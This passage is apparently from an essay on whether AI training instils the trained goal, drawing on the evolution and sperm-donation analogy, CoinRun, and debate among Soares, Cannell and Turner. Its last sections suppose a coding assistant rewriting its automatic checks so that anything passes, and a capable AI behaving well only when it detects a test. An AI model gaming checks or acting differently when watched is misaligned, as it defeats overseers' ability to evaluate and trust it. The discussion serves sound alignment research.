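Cannell denied that humans are even an example of the "not necessarily" claim. He wrote that an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin wanted fitness in every sense that matters, whether or not he had a word for it. His opponent replied by proposing that they discuss a different claim, that a trained system that wants Y, which is not X but usually goes with it, will end up producing a lot of X. The opponent thought that it sometimes would, but that it would sometimes fail spectacularly, and more often as the system became more powerful and could reach situations unlike any in its training.

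Soares also made the more controversial claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way humans care about fitness. His reason was again that two goals that lead to the same actions in ordinary circumstances tend to lead to different actions at the extremes, and a powerful agent pursuing either goal will go to the extremes.

Sperm donation gives a rough measure of how far people now fall short of the number of children they could have. Suppose an ancestral man typically raised three children but could have raised fifteen if he had cared about nothing else, so he achieved a fifth of what was possible. A modern father of two could have had about 550 children by donating sperm as Meijer did, so he achieves less than half of one per cent. His desires may be the same as his ancestor's, but the number of descendants he could have has risen much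 faster than the number he wants. The gap would be even wider for women if they used every available technique. Ben Pace, another commenter on Soares's post, suggested that a woman who had her eggs removed and found others to carry them might have 50 to 100 children, and at the extreme tens of thousands. These figures apply to one determined person, because there are too few recipients or surrogates for everyone to do this.

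Alex Turner thought the argument from extremes proved too much. He imagined a copy of himself that differed only in valuing coffee at $40 a month. If any mismatch becomes a disaster once an agent pursues its goals in earnest, he and the copy should be deadly enemies, which seems absurd. His example shows that small differences can stay small, but the copy wants nearly everything Turner wants, plus coffee. Most men's goals are further from inclusive fitness, which is either missing from their wants or close to the bottom.

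For an AI system, the difference between having no concern for people and ranking it close to the bottom of its values could be enormous. If the AI controlled vast resources, c would be whatever it gave up by leaving people enough to live well, which might be a minute fraction of what it had. Even a very small concern for people might then be enough. A commenter on Soares's post joked that the difference between a future with a billionth of a billionth of its possible value and one with none is basically nothing, but not literally nothing. The difference would be considerable to the people living in that future. Sperm banks provide no evidence on whether a value is missing or just very weak, because a man donates only if wn > c, so a man whose w is tiny behaves just like one whose w is zero.

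Soares also claimed that AI systems will not by default share any significant part of the universe with us out of a spirit of cooperation. He described the usual reply, which is that an AI must deal with others who treat it better if they can trust it, and that similar pressures made humans nice, fair and honest. Soares called this wishful thinking but left his reasons for another occasion. Human evolution gives the reply some support, since most men would not lie to dozens of women to have more children, even though lying worked for Meijer. Selection evidently left people with scruples that they keep even when breaking them would benefit them. Training might not do the same, because an AI system might not be trained among equals who could punish it.

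Soares also thought human values were harder to instil than fitness because they are much more complex and fragile. Turner replied that complexity depends on the learner, and that human values must be easy for at least one kind of learner, because children acquire them. Turner's reply is encouraging only to the extent that a language model resembles a child. The model learns from human writing, which helps, but it doesn't start with a human brain as a child does.

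### Testing what a trained system wants

An experiment with the video game CoinRun illustrates the claim that training a system toward a goal does not necessarily make it pursue that goal. During training, researchers rewarded the system for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the system often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which had always earned the same reward as going for the coin.

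A sceptic can answer that the system was too simple to understand that the coin was the goal, and that a cleverer one would have understood. The commenter who raised the sperm-bank example under Cannell's essay thought this answer misguided, but noted that the human case is useful against it. A man who knows that a donor may father 25 children understands the objective and still doesn't apply. The example therefore adds to the laboratory evidence by showing that understanding an objective need not lead to wanting it.

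The example can also suggest how to test more capable systems. A good test would give a system a new and easy way to achieve the rewarded outcome, one that its habits would not lead it to use. The system would have to know about the opportunity, be able to use it, lose little by using it and have no stronger aim against it, which are the four conditions that the argument about men requires. For example, developers who had rewarded a programming assistant whenever its code passed a set of automatic checks could let it edit the checks. An assistant that wanted only for the checks to pass would rewrite them so that anything passed, while one that wanted to write working software would leave them alone.

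The developers would be delighted by the assistant that left the checks alone, which exposes an ambiguity in the comparison with evolution. An AI system might miss its training score, or it might miss the purpose for which developers chose that score. Fitness corresponds to the score, and there was no purpose behind it, because selection has no intentions. The commenter who distinguished the claims agreed that developers probably would not want a system that explicitly wanted any outcome simple enough to write down as a reward. Cannell likewise hoped that people would do something other than be fruitful and multiply forever. A man who ignores sperm banks because he loves his children is like an assistant that ignores its score because it cares about its users. Few people would call either one a disaster, and the danger is that a system will miss both the score and the purpose.

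Asking a system what it wants would be a poor test. Randall pointed out that someone who was maximising his fitness would deny it, because admitting it would put people off. A language model has been trained extensively to give acceptable answers, so it would probably do so regardless of what it wanted. Similarly, the donors who rated passing on their genes at 4 out of 5 were hard to tell apart until they had a real opportunity to donate again.

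However, what an AI system does when given an opportunity is less reliable evidence of its goals than it would be for a man. A man who walks past a sperm bank has no reason to think he is being tested, and he would gain nothing by hiding a wish for descendants. A capable AI system might recognise a test and expect its developers to retrain it if it failed. It could then leave the checks alone during the test even if it would tamper with them when it did not expect to be caught.
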